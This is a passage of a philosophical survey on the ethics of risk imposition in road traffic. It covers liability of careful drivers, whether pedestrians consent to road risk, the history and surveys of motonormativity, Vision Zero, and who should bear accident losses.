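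Quong nevertheless thinks the pedestrian may throw the grenade. He believes that everyone may give some priority to their own life, and may kill a non-liable person to save it provided they do not wrongly use that person as a means. In practice, his view and McMahan's differ on whether the driver may fight back. On Quong's view the driver has the same permission as the pedestrian, so he may kill her first to stop her, while McMahan's view implies that he may not.

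Quong argues that the driver is not liable because he wrongs nobody by driving. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) rejects the general principle that an act can make someone liable only if it would wrong somebody. Morality requires more than respect for rights, and Bowen and Goodrich argue that failing to meet its other requirements can be serious enough to make someone liable. This weakens Quong's inference, but it does not by itself show that the careful driver is liable, because he does not seem to have failed any moral requirement.

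### Burri's doubts about responsibility

Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, also concludes that the careful driver is generally not liable, but she sets aside Quong's argument from benefits and examines McMahan's appeal to responsibility. McMahan needs to distinguish the driver from a man who turns on his hall light and, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, sends a lethal flash of lightning into his neighbour's house. Those who defend McMahan's view say that only the driver could foresee causing harm. But neither man could foresee it if "foreseeable" means that the harm would surprise nobody, and both could if it means that a person could imagine the harm happening.

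A minimum probability would not help much because, as Hurd and Burri both observe, a person's risk varies with the class of people in which one counts him. Burri proposes to call an activity foreseeably risk-imposing if people may engage in it only when they take certain precautions, which is true of driving but not of turning on a light. A driver is then responsible only for the kinds of harm that the precautions are meant to prevent. If the sound of his engine startles a heart patient and causes a heart attack, he is no more responsible than someone who causes harm by turning on a light.

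Burri repairs McMahan's distinction, then asks why it should decide who dies. McMahan's side relies on luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck, unless that luck came from a gamble they could reasonably have declined. Burri replies with the example of a driver whose disability makes walking painful. He dislikes driving because of the danger and thinks twice before leaving home. The pedestrian loves walking and cycling and has never held a licence. He can live about as well as the pedestrian does only if he drives, so it seems unfair to make him bear the harm from a gamble he would gladly have avoided.

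Burri then imagines a society in which everyone has the same abilities and preferences. Everyone could take public transport, but they all choose to drive about equally often because it is slightly more convenient. When someone's car veers towards a pedestrian, she can say that the driver chose to drive. But she makes the same choice on other days, and only luck has made him the driver this time. Burri notes that Fletcher gives a similar reason for not holding careful drivers strictly liable when their risks are symmetrical.

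Even where people differ, a society could make drivers bear the losses from careful driving or leave those losses with whoever suffers them. If everyone has equally good options, can avoid the gambles and knows the rule in advance, luck egalitarians have no reason to prefer either rule. The first makes driving slightly less attractive, and the second does the same for walking. Choosing between them requires some further moral reason.

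Burri concludes that responsibility supports the driver's liability only if five conditions hold:

1. People have substantively equal opportunities.
2. They can reasonably avoid the risky activity.
3. Everyone knows that those who engage in it must absorb the harm.
4. An independent moral reason favours this rule.
5. People differ enough that the risks are not reciprocal.

She thinks these conditions do not generally hold in the real world. She also suspects that whether a person is liable should not depend so heavily on how just his society is. She therefore leans towards culpability as the ground of liability, and the careful driver is not culpable.

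Burri's argument works best between people who both drive. A pedestrian who never drives can accept everything Burri claims about the uniform society and object that she does not live in one. The pedestrian still has to answer the case of the disabled driver, but most people driving to the cinema are not in his position.

### Frowe's objection to counting the benefits of other journeys

In 2022 the philosopher Helen Frowe objected to the way Quong uses the practice to justify the driver's trip. Her argument has the following steps:

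1. If someone imposes a risk on others as a side effect, only the good that this particular act might produce can justify the risk.
2. The driver's trip might produce an afternoon's entertainment. It does not produce ambulance journeys, bus services or deliveries.
3. The benefits of ambulances, buses and deliveries therefore cannot justify the trip.
4. If the pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home, this must be because moderate entertainment is enough to justify so small a risk.
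5. She then has no right against anyone else who imposes the same risk for an equal good, whatever the activity.

Frowe supports the first step by pointing out that Quong treats risks and benefits differently. Quong judges the risk of each journey separately, so the fact that driving is usually safe does not justify driving on a dangerously icy road. But he weighs each journey's risk against the benefits of all careful driving. Frowe asks why, if the benefits of the whole practice count, only low-risk journeys should be justified.

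Frowe also describes a surgeon who must turn on the light in an operating theatre during dangerous surges of electricity. Turning it on will save a patient's life but has a 0.01 chance of giving someone else moderate burns. Even if saving the patient justifies that risk, it does not follow that a man at home may impose any extra risk by turning on his hall light, because his light does nothing for the patient. Frowe sees no moral connection between the two acts just because both involve turning on a light. What happens to other people who flip switches is at most evidence of how dangerous it is to flip one. If the man knows that his own switch has a 0.9 chance of burning someone seriously, the usual safety of switches is irrelevant, and flipping it is as bad as throwing a grenade with the same chance of causing serious burns.

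Frowe compares a driver, a rider and a hunter, who all expect moderate enjoyment from their outings. The driver's trip to the cinema has a 0.00001 chance of threatening a pedestrian's life. The rider imposes the same chance because she might faultlessly lose control of her horse, and so does the hunter, who is shooting legally for sport. Quong can count the benefits of driving in the driver's favour, while riding and recreational shooting bring little benefit to people who don't take part. Frowe thinks that, despite this difference, if the pedestrian has no right against the driver's risk, she has none against the rider's or the hunter's.

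The figure of 0.00001 is much too high for a real trip to the cinema. At the American rate of roughly one death per 80 million miles, someone would have to drive about 800 miles to have that chance of being involved in any death, let alone the death of one particular pedestrian. But the comparison only requires the three risks to be equal, so a smaller number would work as well.

Frowe's view is stricter than Quong's about some journeys. On her view, a man who drives with perfect care on his way to murder his wife wrongs the pedestrians he passes, because the general benefits of careful driving cannot justify his trip. Driving for no reason at all, not even slight amusement, would also be wrong if it foreseeably put anyone at risk. Nor does her view let people impose ever larger risks for ever greater pleasures, since she thinks there is plausibly a limit to the risk anyone may impose except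 to prevent serious harm.

### General rules, mixed purposes and shared roads

Quong (2024) lists a 2022 publication in which he replies to Frowe and three other critics. A defender of practices can answer Frowe in several ways, whether or not Quong would choose them.

One answer is that traffic rules have to be general. The police cannot ask every driver whether the trip is worthwhile, so the best rule lets people drive for any reason as long as they drive carefully. If the rule is justified, each journey under it may seem justified too. Frowe grants that checking might cost too much or invade people's privacy, but she denies that this makes each journey justified. A society may have good reason not to stop people from imposing unjustified risks, but the risks are still unjustified.

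This seems right about the law, but Quong can also apply the point to moral rights. He asks what people can reasonably demand of one another in general. Someone who turns on a light cannot tell which rare occasion will cause harm, so he could be sure of causing none only by never turning one on. A careful driver is in the same position, because he does not know which journey will end in an accident. This is a good reason to judge his journeys together when they differ only in how they happen to turn out. It gives little support for grouping them with an ambulance driver's journeys, or even for grouping his own trips to the hospital with his trips to the cinema, because he can tell these apart in advance.

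Frowe can accept a defender's reply that purposes are often mixed. If a man sees a film, collects his mother's medicine on the way home and gives a neighbour a lift, these benefits all belong to his own trip, so she can count them without appealing to the practice. She also suggests that when the risk is very small, the benefit of avoiding a tiresome calculation may sometimes justify simply going ahead, so a driver need not weigh up every errand. This concession does not help a driver who knows that his journey is pointless, because he has no need to calculate.

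The strongest connection between journeys is that they depend on the same roads. Ambulances need roads, and a country may build and maintain them only if enough people drive. Frowe considers this in a note and answers that demand in industrialised countries is well past the level required. One person cancelling a trip to the cinema would therefore not cause a road to close.

Her answer is incomplete. A trip's chance of killing someone is also tiny, but she still counts it. If the trip has some small chance of keeping a rural petrol station or a minor road open, she should count that too. But the defender then has to count all the effects of an extra car, which in a crowded city may delay the bus and the ambulance. Shared infrastructure can therefore justify some journeys a little, depending on the place, but it does not give every driver a share of the credit for emergency services. People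 can also pay for roads through taxes without making the trip.

### Frowe's condition of bearing the cost

If Frowe is right, only the driver's own benefit from the trip can justify it, and Smith's worry about devaluing rights returns. Frowe can answer it by separating two rights that Quong ties together. The pedestrian may have no right that the driver not drive, but still have a right that he not kill her. She can reasonably demand that he not force her to bear the costs of his risk. Frowe makes this a condition of taking self-interested risks like his. The driver may set out only if he is willing to bear at least the foreseeable costs himself, which Frowe calls internalising them.

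Frowe supports this with the example of a smaller accident. Bobby's brakes fail through no fault of his own, and his car hits Alice's fence. Most people think he should pay for the fence, even though driving benefits everyone. Frowe thinks the same principle applies before the collision. Alice may do proportionate damage to the car to save her fence, and she would owe Bobby nothing. By the same reasoning, the pedestrian may throw the grenade, and the driver may not kill her to prevent it. Frowe reaches the same verdict as McMahan, while Quong would allow the pedestrian and the driver to use force against each other.

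The condition also explains activities that are awkward for Quong's account. People who play frisbee in a park create a small risk for passers-by, who get almost nothing in return, so the practice does not benefit everyone. Quong allows that permission for abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping tigers, might depend on a fund for the victims, but frisbee isn't one of these. Frisbee is also not very important, and players could give it up without losing much, so his own criteria seem to count against it. Frowe can permit it because the players will bear the cost if they hurt someone.

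Quong objects that self-defence is an unreliable way to distribute harm. If a risky activity is permissible only because its victims can shift the harm back, and only 40 per cent of them can, it should apparently be banned in the remaining cases. Frowe replies that victims who can defend themselves may do so, and others can claim compensation afterwards, perhaps from a scheme to which all drivers contribute. A high enough proportion of potential victims must have one of these remedies. Her reply assumes that the two remedies have a common basis, which Quong denies. *Defensive and Remedial Liability* defends a general thesis of this kind, that the same or very similar considerations make people liable to defensive measures and to non-punitive remedies.

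The reply is more convincing for property damage than for deaths. A driver can pay to replace a fence, but cannot take on the harm of a death after it has happened. Frowe accepts that compensation often fails to put things right, and she uses this as a reason to let victims defend themselves before they are harmed. But pedestrians hardly ever carry a weapon that could stop a car. Most people killed by careful drivers therefore still suffer the worst of the harm, even if the driver was willing to bear it.

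Frowe's condition also leaves unclear what drivers must be willing to do. Many careful drivers would pay for a fence and insure themselves against injuring someone, but would fight for their lives if a pedestrian tried to blow up their car. If the condition covers that situation, many ordinary journeys are impermissible because of what the driver would do in an emergency that will almost certainly never arise. If it covers only payment, it does not support her verdict that the driver may not fight back. She could answer that the condition concerns what drivers owe and that few people are tested on it. It would then be more useful for settling claims after an accident than for deciding whether to set out.

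Burri's cases raise further problems for Frowe. Accepting Frowe's condition would be a heavy burden for the disabled driver, who needs to drive and would also have to bear the harm. Frowe suggests one possible exemption, for people such as paramedics whom the community appoints to carry out shared duties, but the disabled driver is not one of them. In the uniform society, it is hard to see why fairness requires the driver to bear a loss that the other person was equally likely to cause. Frowe can appeal to the common intuition that Bobby should pay for the fence, and that may be the independent moral reason that Burri asks for. But people may have this intuition partly because they imagine Alice merely standing in her garden.

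Frowe's own justification is also closer to Quong's than her objection suggests. She says people may impose small risks for their own ends because it is generally important that each person be allowed some risky activities, and a total ban would leave too little room for good and autonomous lives. This argument defends a general permission, though one that covers riding and frisbee as well as driving. It doesn't credit the driver with the good that ambulances do, but it still relies on more than the value of one afternoon at the cinema. The pedestrian can also ask whether she has a fair share of that freedom, and she may not if she is a child or is afraid to cross the road.

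## Whether anyone agreed: consent, habit and the history of motor traffic

Quong and Frowe both ask whether a driver's reasons are good enough to justify the risk to a pedestrian. If the pedestrian had agreed to the risk, they would hardly need to ask. People often suggest that she has agreed when they say that society accepts a certain number of road deaths in exchange for getting about, but only some meanings of "accepts" would give a driver permission to endanger anyone.

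### Four meanings of acceptance

A person gives actual consent when she knows roughly what the risk is, could refuse it, and tells the other person she permits it, as a patient does before an operation. Taking part can also imply consent. Someone who joins a rugby game accepts the ordinary knocks, because everyone understands what joining means and nobody has to play. Philosophers also call a rule acceptable if reasonable people would agree to it on fair terms, whether or not anyone has asked them. And people accept some things only in the sense that they are used to them and no longer object.

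A woman drives twelve miles to work because there is no bus, a man who has never driven walks to the shops, and a six-year-old girl walks to school. None of them has given actual consent to the risks of traffic, because nobody asked them. If drivers needed consent from everyone along the route, any one person could block the trip, and the result would be what Hansson calls a society of stalemates.

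Implied consent fits the commuter best. She applied for a licence, knows that people die on the roads, and drives every day. Fletcher relies on a similar idea when he says that people who take up driving give up some of their security. But her driving shows only that she prefers the risk to losing her job. David Hume made the same objection to theories of tacit consent to government. He argued that a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. If a bus ran every ten minutes, the commuter's choice to drive would be better evidence that she accepted the risk. The exchange argument may justify the risk that other drivers impose on her even without her consent.

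The man who walks takes part in traffic only by leaving his house. If that counted as consent, he would permit drivers to endanger him whenever he went outdoors, and his permission would mean very little because he could not withhold it. The girl is too young to consent, and her parents can hardly consent for her, because they have no more power than the commuter to refuse a passing driver.

Hypothetical agreement among reasonable people can cover all three, because it does not require anyone to have actually agreed. Whether reasonable people would agree depends on the alternatives, as Quong's claim about benefits does. The man who walks might prefer today's traffic to none and still reasonably reject it if his town could slow the cars down. A trustee choosing for the girl would probably do the same. Working out what reasonable people would accept therefore requires first working out what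 is fair, so their hypothetical agreement is not separate evidence that present traffic is fair.

Everyone is habituated to traffic, including the girl, who learned to stop at the kerb before she could read. Habituation doesn't give drivers permission to put people at risk, since people can get used to an injustice. But it is the easiest kind of acceptance to observe, and people who cite the lack of protest about road deaths usually have no evidence of any other kind.

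### Why nobody can avoid the roads

Consent can be implied only if people have a tolerable way to opt out. Guillery argues in his essay for the Blog of the APA that nobody has one, because most useful land is closed to the public. In *Freedom to Roam*, Brinkmann (2022) observes that American law and many other legal systems strongly favour owners' right to keep people out. Roads are mostly the gaps between enclosed pieces of land. Cars and trains make movement easier, but without roads most people could not go anywhere or meet anyone unless a landowner let them.

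Guillery concludes that enclosing land would be plainly unjust if it left people unable to move, so whether enclosure is just depends partly on how well the roads allow everyone to get about. He also concludes that people need common rules because enclosure pushes everyone into the same narrow space, and that they must either settle those rules together or force them on one another. He adds a premise from relational egalitarianism, the view that it is wrong for people to relate to each other as superiors and inferiors without good reason. On his view, it is an injustice as well as bad planning when a road system marginalises people, whether because a small, unaccountable group makes the rules or because the design lets some people reach jobs and company much more easily than others.

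Moving house would do little to help a commuter avoid the risks of traffic, because the next town also has roads, and someone else has made the rules there. But a person who dislikes the risks of skiing can stay off the slopes. A right to roam, which lets the public cross private land, would help a walker avoid a dangerous country lane, but it would not help him cross a city to the supermarket.

Guillery's argument works better against the state than against the driver. The state enforces both the landowner's boundary and the speed limit, whereas the driver did not enclose the land, so arguably the pedestrian's dependence on roads gives her no complaint against him. The argument also doesn't show that cars should leave the roads, because the commuter depends on the road for driving as much as the man depends on it for walking, and nobody can fairly tell either of them to go elsewhere.

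### Is road risk voluntary?

Some risk analysts have inferred what people accept from what they do. Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology by trial, error and correction. If so, historical accident figures should show which risks people accept. He compared these figures for voluntary and involuntary activities. Otway and Cohen contrasted this method with surveying people in *Revealed Preferences* (1975).

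By this method, road travel looks like a risk that people take willingly. They know about accidents, and many choose how far to drive, how fast, and in what car. But the method works only if the people who are harmed can get the harm corrected. Starr warned that authorities or dogma can influence which involuntary risks the public accepts, and gave a war as one example. He also thought motor travel needed special comment. One difficulty is that a single accident total combines people who drove for pleasure, people who had no other way to get to work, and people who were walking.

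Even someone who chooses a journey may not have chosen its danger. A commuter decides to go to work, but engineers designed the junction and officials set the speed limit. Tingvall and Lie build their argument on this point in *The Concept of "Acceptable Risk" Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021). They describe acceptable risk as definable in two ways, either as the level people seem to tolerate now or as a level fixed in advance. Aviation, railways, medicine and workplaces have fixed levels, which authorities seem to use where people are exposed to risk passively. On the roads, authorities have traditionally treated users as active participants who accept the current risk. Tingvall and Lie think road users should mostly be treated as passive victims of whatever safety measures others have chosen.

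Tingvall and Lie estimate that road risk would have to be 100 to 1,000 times lower to meet the kind of standard used elsewhere. With the same amount of travel, the United States would have had between about 39 and 390 road deaths in 2024 instead of 39,254. Planners would also have to treat safety as a limit that every road must meet, and could no longer weigh deaths against construction costs or minutes saved.

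Drivers, however, are less passive than airline passengers. More than a quarter of deaths in the Ohio data involved impaired drivers, and no airline passenger can raise the risk in that way. The argument is strongest for the girl walking to school, who controls almost nothing except where she walks. But she and the drivers use the same street, so a speed limit low enough for her would also bind drivers who are willing to risk their own lives. Whether a road system could reach the target without imposing an unbearable burden is a further question, and it matters a great deal to the commuter with no bus.

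### How American streets became places for cars

The change was much more contested in American cities than in Starr's account, which suggests that people gradually found a balance they could live with through trial and error. *A history of "jaywalking"* (2009) quotes the historian Peter Norton on a 1926 report for a Chicago business association, which described an old common-law rule that everyone had an equal right in the highway and had to take care not to injure others.

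*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) estimates that traffic probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians. In 1920 a Milwaukee schoolteacher wrote to her newspaper to ask whether streets were "for commercial and pleasure traffic alone". In 1923 a St. Louis newspaper printed a cartoon called "The Modern Moloch", after a god to whom people sacrificed their children. In it, a driver kneels before the front of a car and offers it a bowl of dead children (99% Invisible, *The Modern Moloch*).

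Most judges took the pedestrians' side. One in Chicago ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city and not to motorists, and another in Illinois later struck down a town's rule that people must cross at right angles or on crosswalks. When New York police arrested small boys for playing in busy streets, the parents were so angry that the police soon stopped. The law also restricted cars directly, and in 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour. Such limits were almost impossible to enforce, so many people called for governors, devices that prevent a car from exceeding a set speed. Of the police chiefs who answered a magazine survey in 1926, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them.

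Motor clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who called themselves "motordom", had good reason to worry, because a car that could go no faster than a horse was hardly worth buying. Norton (2008) argues in *Fighting Traffic* that they won by changing what the debate was about. Parents had asked who was guilty when a car killed a child, and engineers had asked how to use street space efficiently. From the mid-1920s, motordom talked about freedom and described low speed limits as oppression. It also promoted "jaywalker", an obscure Midwestern insult, as a name for people who crossed the street where they always had.

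By 1930 most street users agreed that streets were chiefly for motor vehicles, although most city families still had no car. Norton thinks even most jaywalkers would by then have agreed that they were jaywalking. *When Did Jaywalking Become Crime* (Legal History Blog, 2012) quotes him telling the *Atlantic* that people now treat a child's death under a car as a private loss for the family to grieve.

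Persuasion explains only part of this. Norton also describes how motorists forced people off the roadway, so that pedestrians learned to keep out of the way and taught their children to look both ways. They began to comply out of fear well before most of them agreed that the street belonged to cars. Later, the alternatives to driving disappeared. Until the 1960s, state and federal governments accepted responsibility for almost no city transport except highways. The commuter may lack a bus partly because of such decisions, so her driving cannot show that she consented to them.

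Other historians give the public a larger role. Scott Bottles, whom Norton quotes, concluded that the people of Los Angeles chose to make driving easier as an alternative to public transport. Norton's own notes contain some evidence for this view. In November 1923, Cincinnati voters rejected an ordinance that would have required speed governors on cars, by seven to one according to a headline that Norton cites. Days earlier, a trade journal had warned car dealers that traffic would eventually hurt their income if they did not help to regulate it. Even after a campaign by one side, a majority that large suggests that many people wanted fast cars or at least disliked governors. But the children who died in the streets had no vote, and we cannot infer from one city's ballot what Americans elsewhere would have chosen.

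### Double standards in surveys

If people have merely got used to the harm from cars, they might judge it more leniently than similar harm from other sources. Walker, Tapp and Davis tested this in Britain in *Motonormativity* (2023). The title is their word for the shared, largely unconscious assumption that people travel mainly by car and must go on doing so. In October 2016 YouGov put five statements to 2,157 adults. About half, chosen at random, read statements about motoring, and the rest read versions with a few words changed. Seventy-five per cent agreed that people should not smoke in crowded areas where others have to breathe the fumes, but only 17 per cent said the same of driving.

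Goddard (2024), in *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, repeated the experiment with 403 Americans and found a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each version.

| Statement, shortened | Car version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| If someone leaves a car (belongings) in the street and it is stolen, the police should not have to act | 1.9 | 36.4 |
| A delivery driver (chef) may bend a few rules | 8.9 | 5.9 |
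| Anyone who drives (works) has to accept that they could be seriously injured | 74.7 | 34.3 |
| There is no point expecting people to drive (drink) less, so society must accept the consequences | 27.5 | 15.0 |
| People should not drive (smoke) in populated areas where others breathe the fumes | 19.6 | 93.6 |

Three-quarters of respondents agreed that drivers must accept the risk of serious injury. The statement concerns only people who drive, so it does not tell us whether respondents thought that all road users, including pedestrians, must accept the risk. More people accepted the consequences of driving than of drinking, but 55 per cent of respondents disagreed that society must accept the consequences of driving.

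In the British survey, people who did not drive mostly answered as drivers did, though they were more willing to keep cars out of crowded areas (31 per cent agreed, against 18 per cent of drivers). Walker and colleagues suggest that non-drivers have absorbed the majority's outlook. That may be true of some, but others may have thought about it and concluded that traffic is worth the harm. The survey results don't distinguish between the two groups.

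Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025), in *Why do cars get a free ride?*, gave both versions of each statement to the same 2,035 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Respondents still objected much more to smoke than to exhaust, by 2.15 points on a seven-point scale. On two of the five pairs, however, they judged cars more harshly. They were less inclined to say that nothing could stop traffic deaths than that nothing could stop deaths from disease, and they were more willing to tax non-cyclists to support cyclists than to tax non-drivers to support drivers. Answers to the five pairs were only weakly related (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that runs up to 1, was 0.28), so the combined scores, which were lowest in the Netherlands, probably do not measure a single attitude. The samples also did not represent the three populations.

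Critics have also questioned whether the paired statements are alike. Streetsblog USA's *The Dangers of Driving Are Way More Normalized Than We Think* (2023) reports the objection that driving delivers goods everyone uses, while a cigarette benefits only the smoker and the company that sold it. A smoker can step outside, but a commuter can't leave her car at the edge of town if no bus goes further. In *Systemic motonormativity* (2025), Sliacan and Cibik object that calling the difference a bias assumes there is some unbiased judgment to compare it with. They think motonormativity is better understood as a hierarchy built into the transport system than as a fault in people's thinking.

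These objections weaken the claim that people are irrational about cars, but they do not support using public acceptance as evidence of fairness. If people tolerate exhaust because driving is useful, their tolerance adds nothing to the argument from benefits. If they tolerate it because they grew up with it, their tolerance is not evidence of fairness. It would count for more if they still approved after considering who bears the danger and comparing present traffic with a realistic alternative, but participants in these experiments were not asked to do this.

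### Voting on traffic law

A defender of traffic can reply that democratic control might stand in for individual consent, since no large society obtains everyone's consent to anything. Elected parliaments and councils make traffic law, people who never drive can vote, and anyone who thinks the speed limit is too high can campaign to lower it.

This reply is right that drivers need one set of rules, and that a fair vote gives the losers a reason to obey rules they dislike. The commuter and the man who walks both have a say, which is more than the residents of Chandler had over Google's trial. But a law can have authority and still treat some people unfairly. If seven drivers outvote three walkers, the walkers may have a duty to obey the speed limit when they cycle, but they still bear most of the danger. The girl has no vote, so her claim depends on whether others are willing to speak for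 her.

Guillery's worry about small, unaccountable groups applies here too, since legislators may listen more to organised motorists than to people on foot. Voters may also misjudge one another. In the survey by Walker and te Brömmelstroet, 66 per cent of Americans thought they supported travel without cars more than other people in their area did, and only 8 per cent thought they supported it less. If people who want change believe they are a small minority, they may keep quiet or stay away from a referendum. Walker and te Brömmelstroet therefore prefer representative polls to referendums. Walker, Tapp and Davis had earlier asked governments to check every decision from a non-driver's viewpoint, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Essential Evidence 4 Scotland No 89 Motonormativity* (2024). Such a check would give the man who walks some protection even when he is outvoted.

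The reply from democracy is most convincing where voters and officials do in fact revise what they accept. In the 1970s Dutch campaigners, many of them mothers, protested under the name "Stop de Kindermoord" ("Stop the Child Murder"). They were making much the same complaint as American parents had made fifty years earlier, but this time the government began to redesign the streets, according to ETA's *Why we tolerate motor-traffic danger and pollution* (2025). (ETA is a British insurer that campaigns for safer streets.)

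Sweden went further in 1997, when its parliament adopted Vision Zero, the policy that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023) write in *The Vision Zero Handbook* that people had long regarded road deaths as a necessary sacrifice for mobility and development. Under Vision Zero, every severe crash is an avoidable failure. Tingvall, who also edited the book, helped create the policy as Sweden's director of traffic safety. In practice the policy moves much of the responsibility from road users to the people who design the system. Where cars and pedestrians mix, for example, engineers are supposed to keep speeds low enough that a collision will not kill.

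Critics call the goal too strict and unrealistic. Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues answer that the approach has repeatedly reduced deaths and serious injuries where authorities apply it systematically, though they edited a handbook on the subject and are hardly neutral. A goal can be useful even if it can't be reached, since people can ask why someone died at a particular crossing without believing there will ever be a year without road deaths. But the critics are right that safety competes with other things people need, such as getting to work.

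Vision Zero did not obtain anyone's individual consent either, and Swedes who obey the law may still drive past the girl on her way to school. Before 1997 an official could have said that a certain number of road deaths were an accepted consequence of traffic, but officials now have to treat each death as a fault in the road system and try to correct it.

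## Who should bear the loss when a careful driver injures someone

Even on a well-designed street, a careful driver will sometimes hit someone. Whether he was entitled to drive and who should pay for the injury are separate questions. People tend to merge them because a driver who was entitled to drive did nothing wrong, and it seems odd to make him pay.

Courts sometimes make people pay for damage they caused while acting reasonably. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, which saved the ship but damaged the dock. The court thought they had acted reasonably but still made the shipowner pay. Keating (2006) uses the case in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* to explain strict liability. A court that finds someone negligent criticises what he did. Under strict liability, it criticises only his failure to pay afterwards,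 so the conduct is permissible provided he repairs the damage. This resembles Frowe's condition that drivers must be willing to bear the costs of their own risks.

Compensating the victim does not make an act permissible. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people load five rounds into a six-chambered gun, aim at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once and pay in full for any injury. Nobody would have to accept this rule, however generous the payment.

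The careful driver has a better case than the shipowner for paying nothing, because he only took a small chance of hurting someone, while the shipowner's crew deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. But the person the driver hits is just as badly hurt as if he had done it deliberately.

### Equal chances and unequal injuries

Suppose one of the ten drivers in the original example breaks a leg and cannot work for a year. Before the crash, all ten had the same chance of injury, so none could complain about the others. But their chances would also have been equal if they had agreed beforehand to split the cost of any injury ten ways, so equal chances are not a reason to leave the whole loss with the injured driver. Fletcher was right that making the other driver pay would only move the loss, but all ten drivers could share it instead.

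Jeremy Waldron's *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995) contains a story, retold by Keating, about how much depends on chance. Two drivers named Fate and Fortune pass through a shopping district at about the speed limit, and each looks away from the road to read about a shoe sale. Nothing happens to Fortune, but the traffic ahead of Fate slows and he hits a motorcyclist, Mr Hurt, who will need a wheelchair for the rest of his life. Hurt sues for $5 million, a modest sum for such an injury but enough to bankrupt Fate, while Fortune owes nothing.

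Neither man was driving carefully, but their lapse was ordinary. Keating cites a 1970 US Department of Transportation study that found that drivers in Washington with no accidents in five years still made at least nine errors in five minutes. If so, almost everyone drives like Fortune, and negligence law ruins the few whose lapses happen to hurt someone. *Accident Law for Egalitarians* objects more generally that undeserved luck should not affect who is liable for accidental losses or who is compensated.

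The legal theorist Diego Papayannis replies that Fate did something Fortune did not, because he injured a man. Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, answers that someone who buys a winning lottery ticket also does something different from someone who buys a losing one, but does not morally deserve the prize. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, since lottery winners keep their money. Keating is more persuasive when he imagines Fate and Fortune discussing which rule to adopt. Before setting off, neither would know which of them would hit someone, so both would have reason to prefer a small regular payment to the chance of ruin.

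Letting Fate off would be unfair to Hurt, who would bear the cost of someone else's carelessness. Keating accepts that negligence law is harsh but thinks it fairer than leaving the loss with the victim. Liability insurance removes much of the harshness because all drivers who sometimes look away share the cost through their premiums, and Hurt is still compensated. *Regarding a Risk‐Pooling System of compensation* (2019) turns this into a general proposal. Everyone who imposes a risk would pay its expected cost into a pool, and anyone injured would draw the actual cost of the injury from it. Unlike the tax Hurd imagined, this pool would compensate people for their injuries, not for mere exposure to risk.

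Keating then extends the argument to careful drivers. If everyone drives carefully, it is a matter of chance who injures someone and who gets hurt. Insurance already spreads the cost of careless accidents among drivers, so he asks why victims should bear the cost of accidents that happen despite careful driving.

### Jeb and the fifty cents

Endörfer analyzes compensation using Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and the person with the strongest objection prevails. On this view, it is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because the ten million cannot add their complaints together.

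Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. On the ex ante view, each person compares her prospects under different rules before anyone knows who will be hurt, so she must discount a severe injury by its improbability. On the ex post view, if someone will predictably suffer the injury, that person's objection counts in full, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. The ex post view also applies in advance, because it is based on the harm people expect a practice to cause.

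Endörfer's main case is Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and does not benefit from air travel. Debris from an aeroplane hits him in his field, and he loses his left arm. Jeb is one of ten million people who live under flight paths and get nothing from flying, and each of them has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime. About ten of them will therefore be hit, and the chance that nobody will be hit is roughly 1 in 22,000.

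The ex ante view easily permits air travel, because a one in a million chance of injury is a much smaller burden than giving up flying. But suppose $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for his injury. One scheme pays this sum to each person who is hit. Another pays fifty cents to each of the ten million people at risk and nothing more to those who are hit. Both should cost about $5 million, and both have an expected value of fifty cents per person. Someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to reject the second scheme and would prefer it if the payment rose to a dollar. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already had his fifty cents. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why this is wrong.

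A defender of the ex ante view could say that we have a general duty to help people in desperate need. Endörfer replies that if this duty requires as much as full compensation, the ex post view can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage of forbidding less. If the duty covers only bandages and a ride to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. A defender could also say that people fear being left without compensation, but a slightly larger payment in advance would make up for that small fear.

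A better reply is that most people are risk-averse and would rather be guaranteed $500,000 if injured than receive fifty cents in advance. Endörfer answers that they would accept a large enough advance payment, such as $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion. Endörfer says this total doesn't matter to contractualists, who refuse to add up small burdens on different people. But if 100 million passengers shared the bill, each would pay $1,000, whereas compensating the victims would cost each of them five cents. A passenger could reasonably object to the larger charge on her own behalf, so at this price the ex ante view does favour paying the victims.

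However, people might accept a few dollars, and then no passenger would have much to complain about. The reply from risk aversion also makes Jeb's claim depend on how much people like him would have accepted to give it up, when it seems to depend on the loss of his arm.

On the ex post view, someone in Jeb's position can reject air travel unless the victims receive enough compensation. Full compensation, in Nozick's sense, leaves a person no worse off than he would have been without the injury. If the victims receive it, the people who would have to give up flying have the strongest objection, and air travel is permissible.

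This view has its own difficulty. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when each of n people has about a 1/n chance of suffering it, which he treats as equivalent to near certainty that someone will. But the chance of at least one victim is then only about 63 per cent, as in the example of the chemical and the river. The result also depends on how many people one counts. If 10,000 people in a town each run Jeb's risk, the chance of any victim is about 1 per cent, so the ex post view might permit flights over the town without compensation but forbid them over the whole country. This makes the view an awkward test of what to permit. The ambiguity matters less for compensation, because a society can promise to pay every victim without predicting how many there will be.

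### Applying the case to a non-driver

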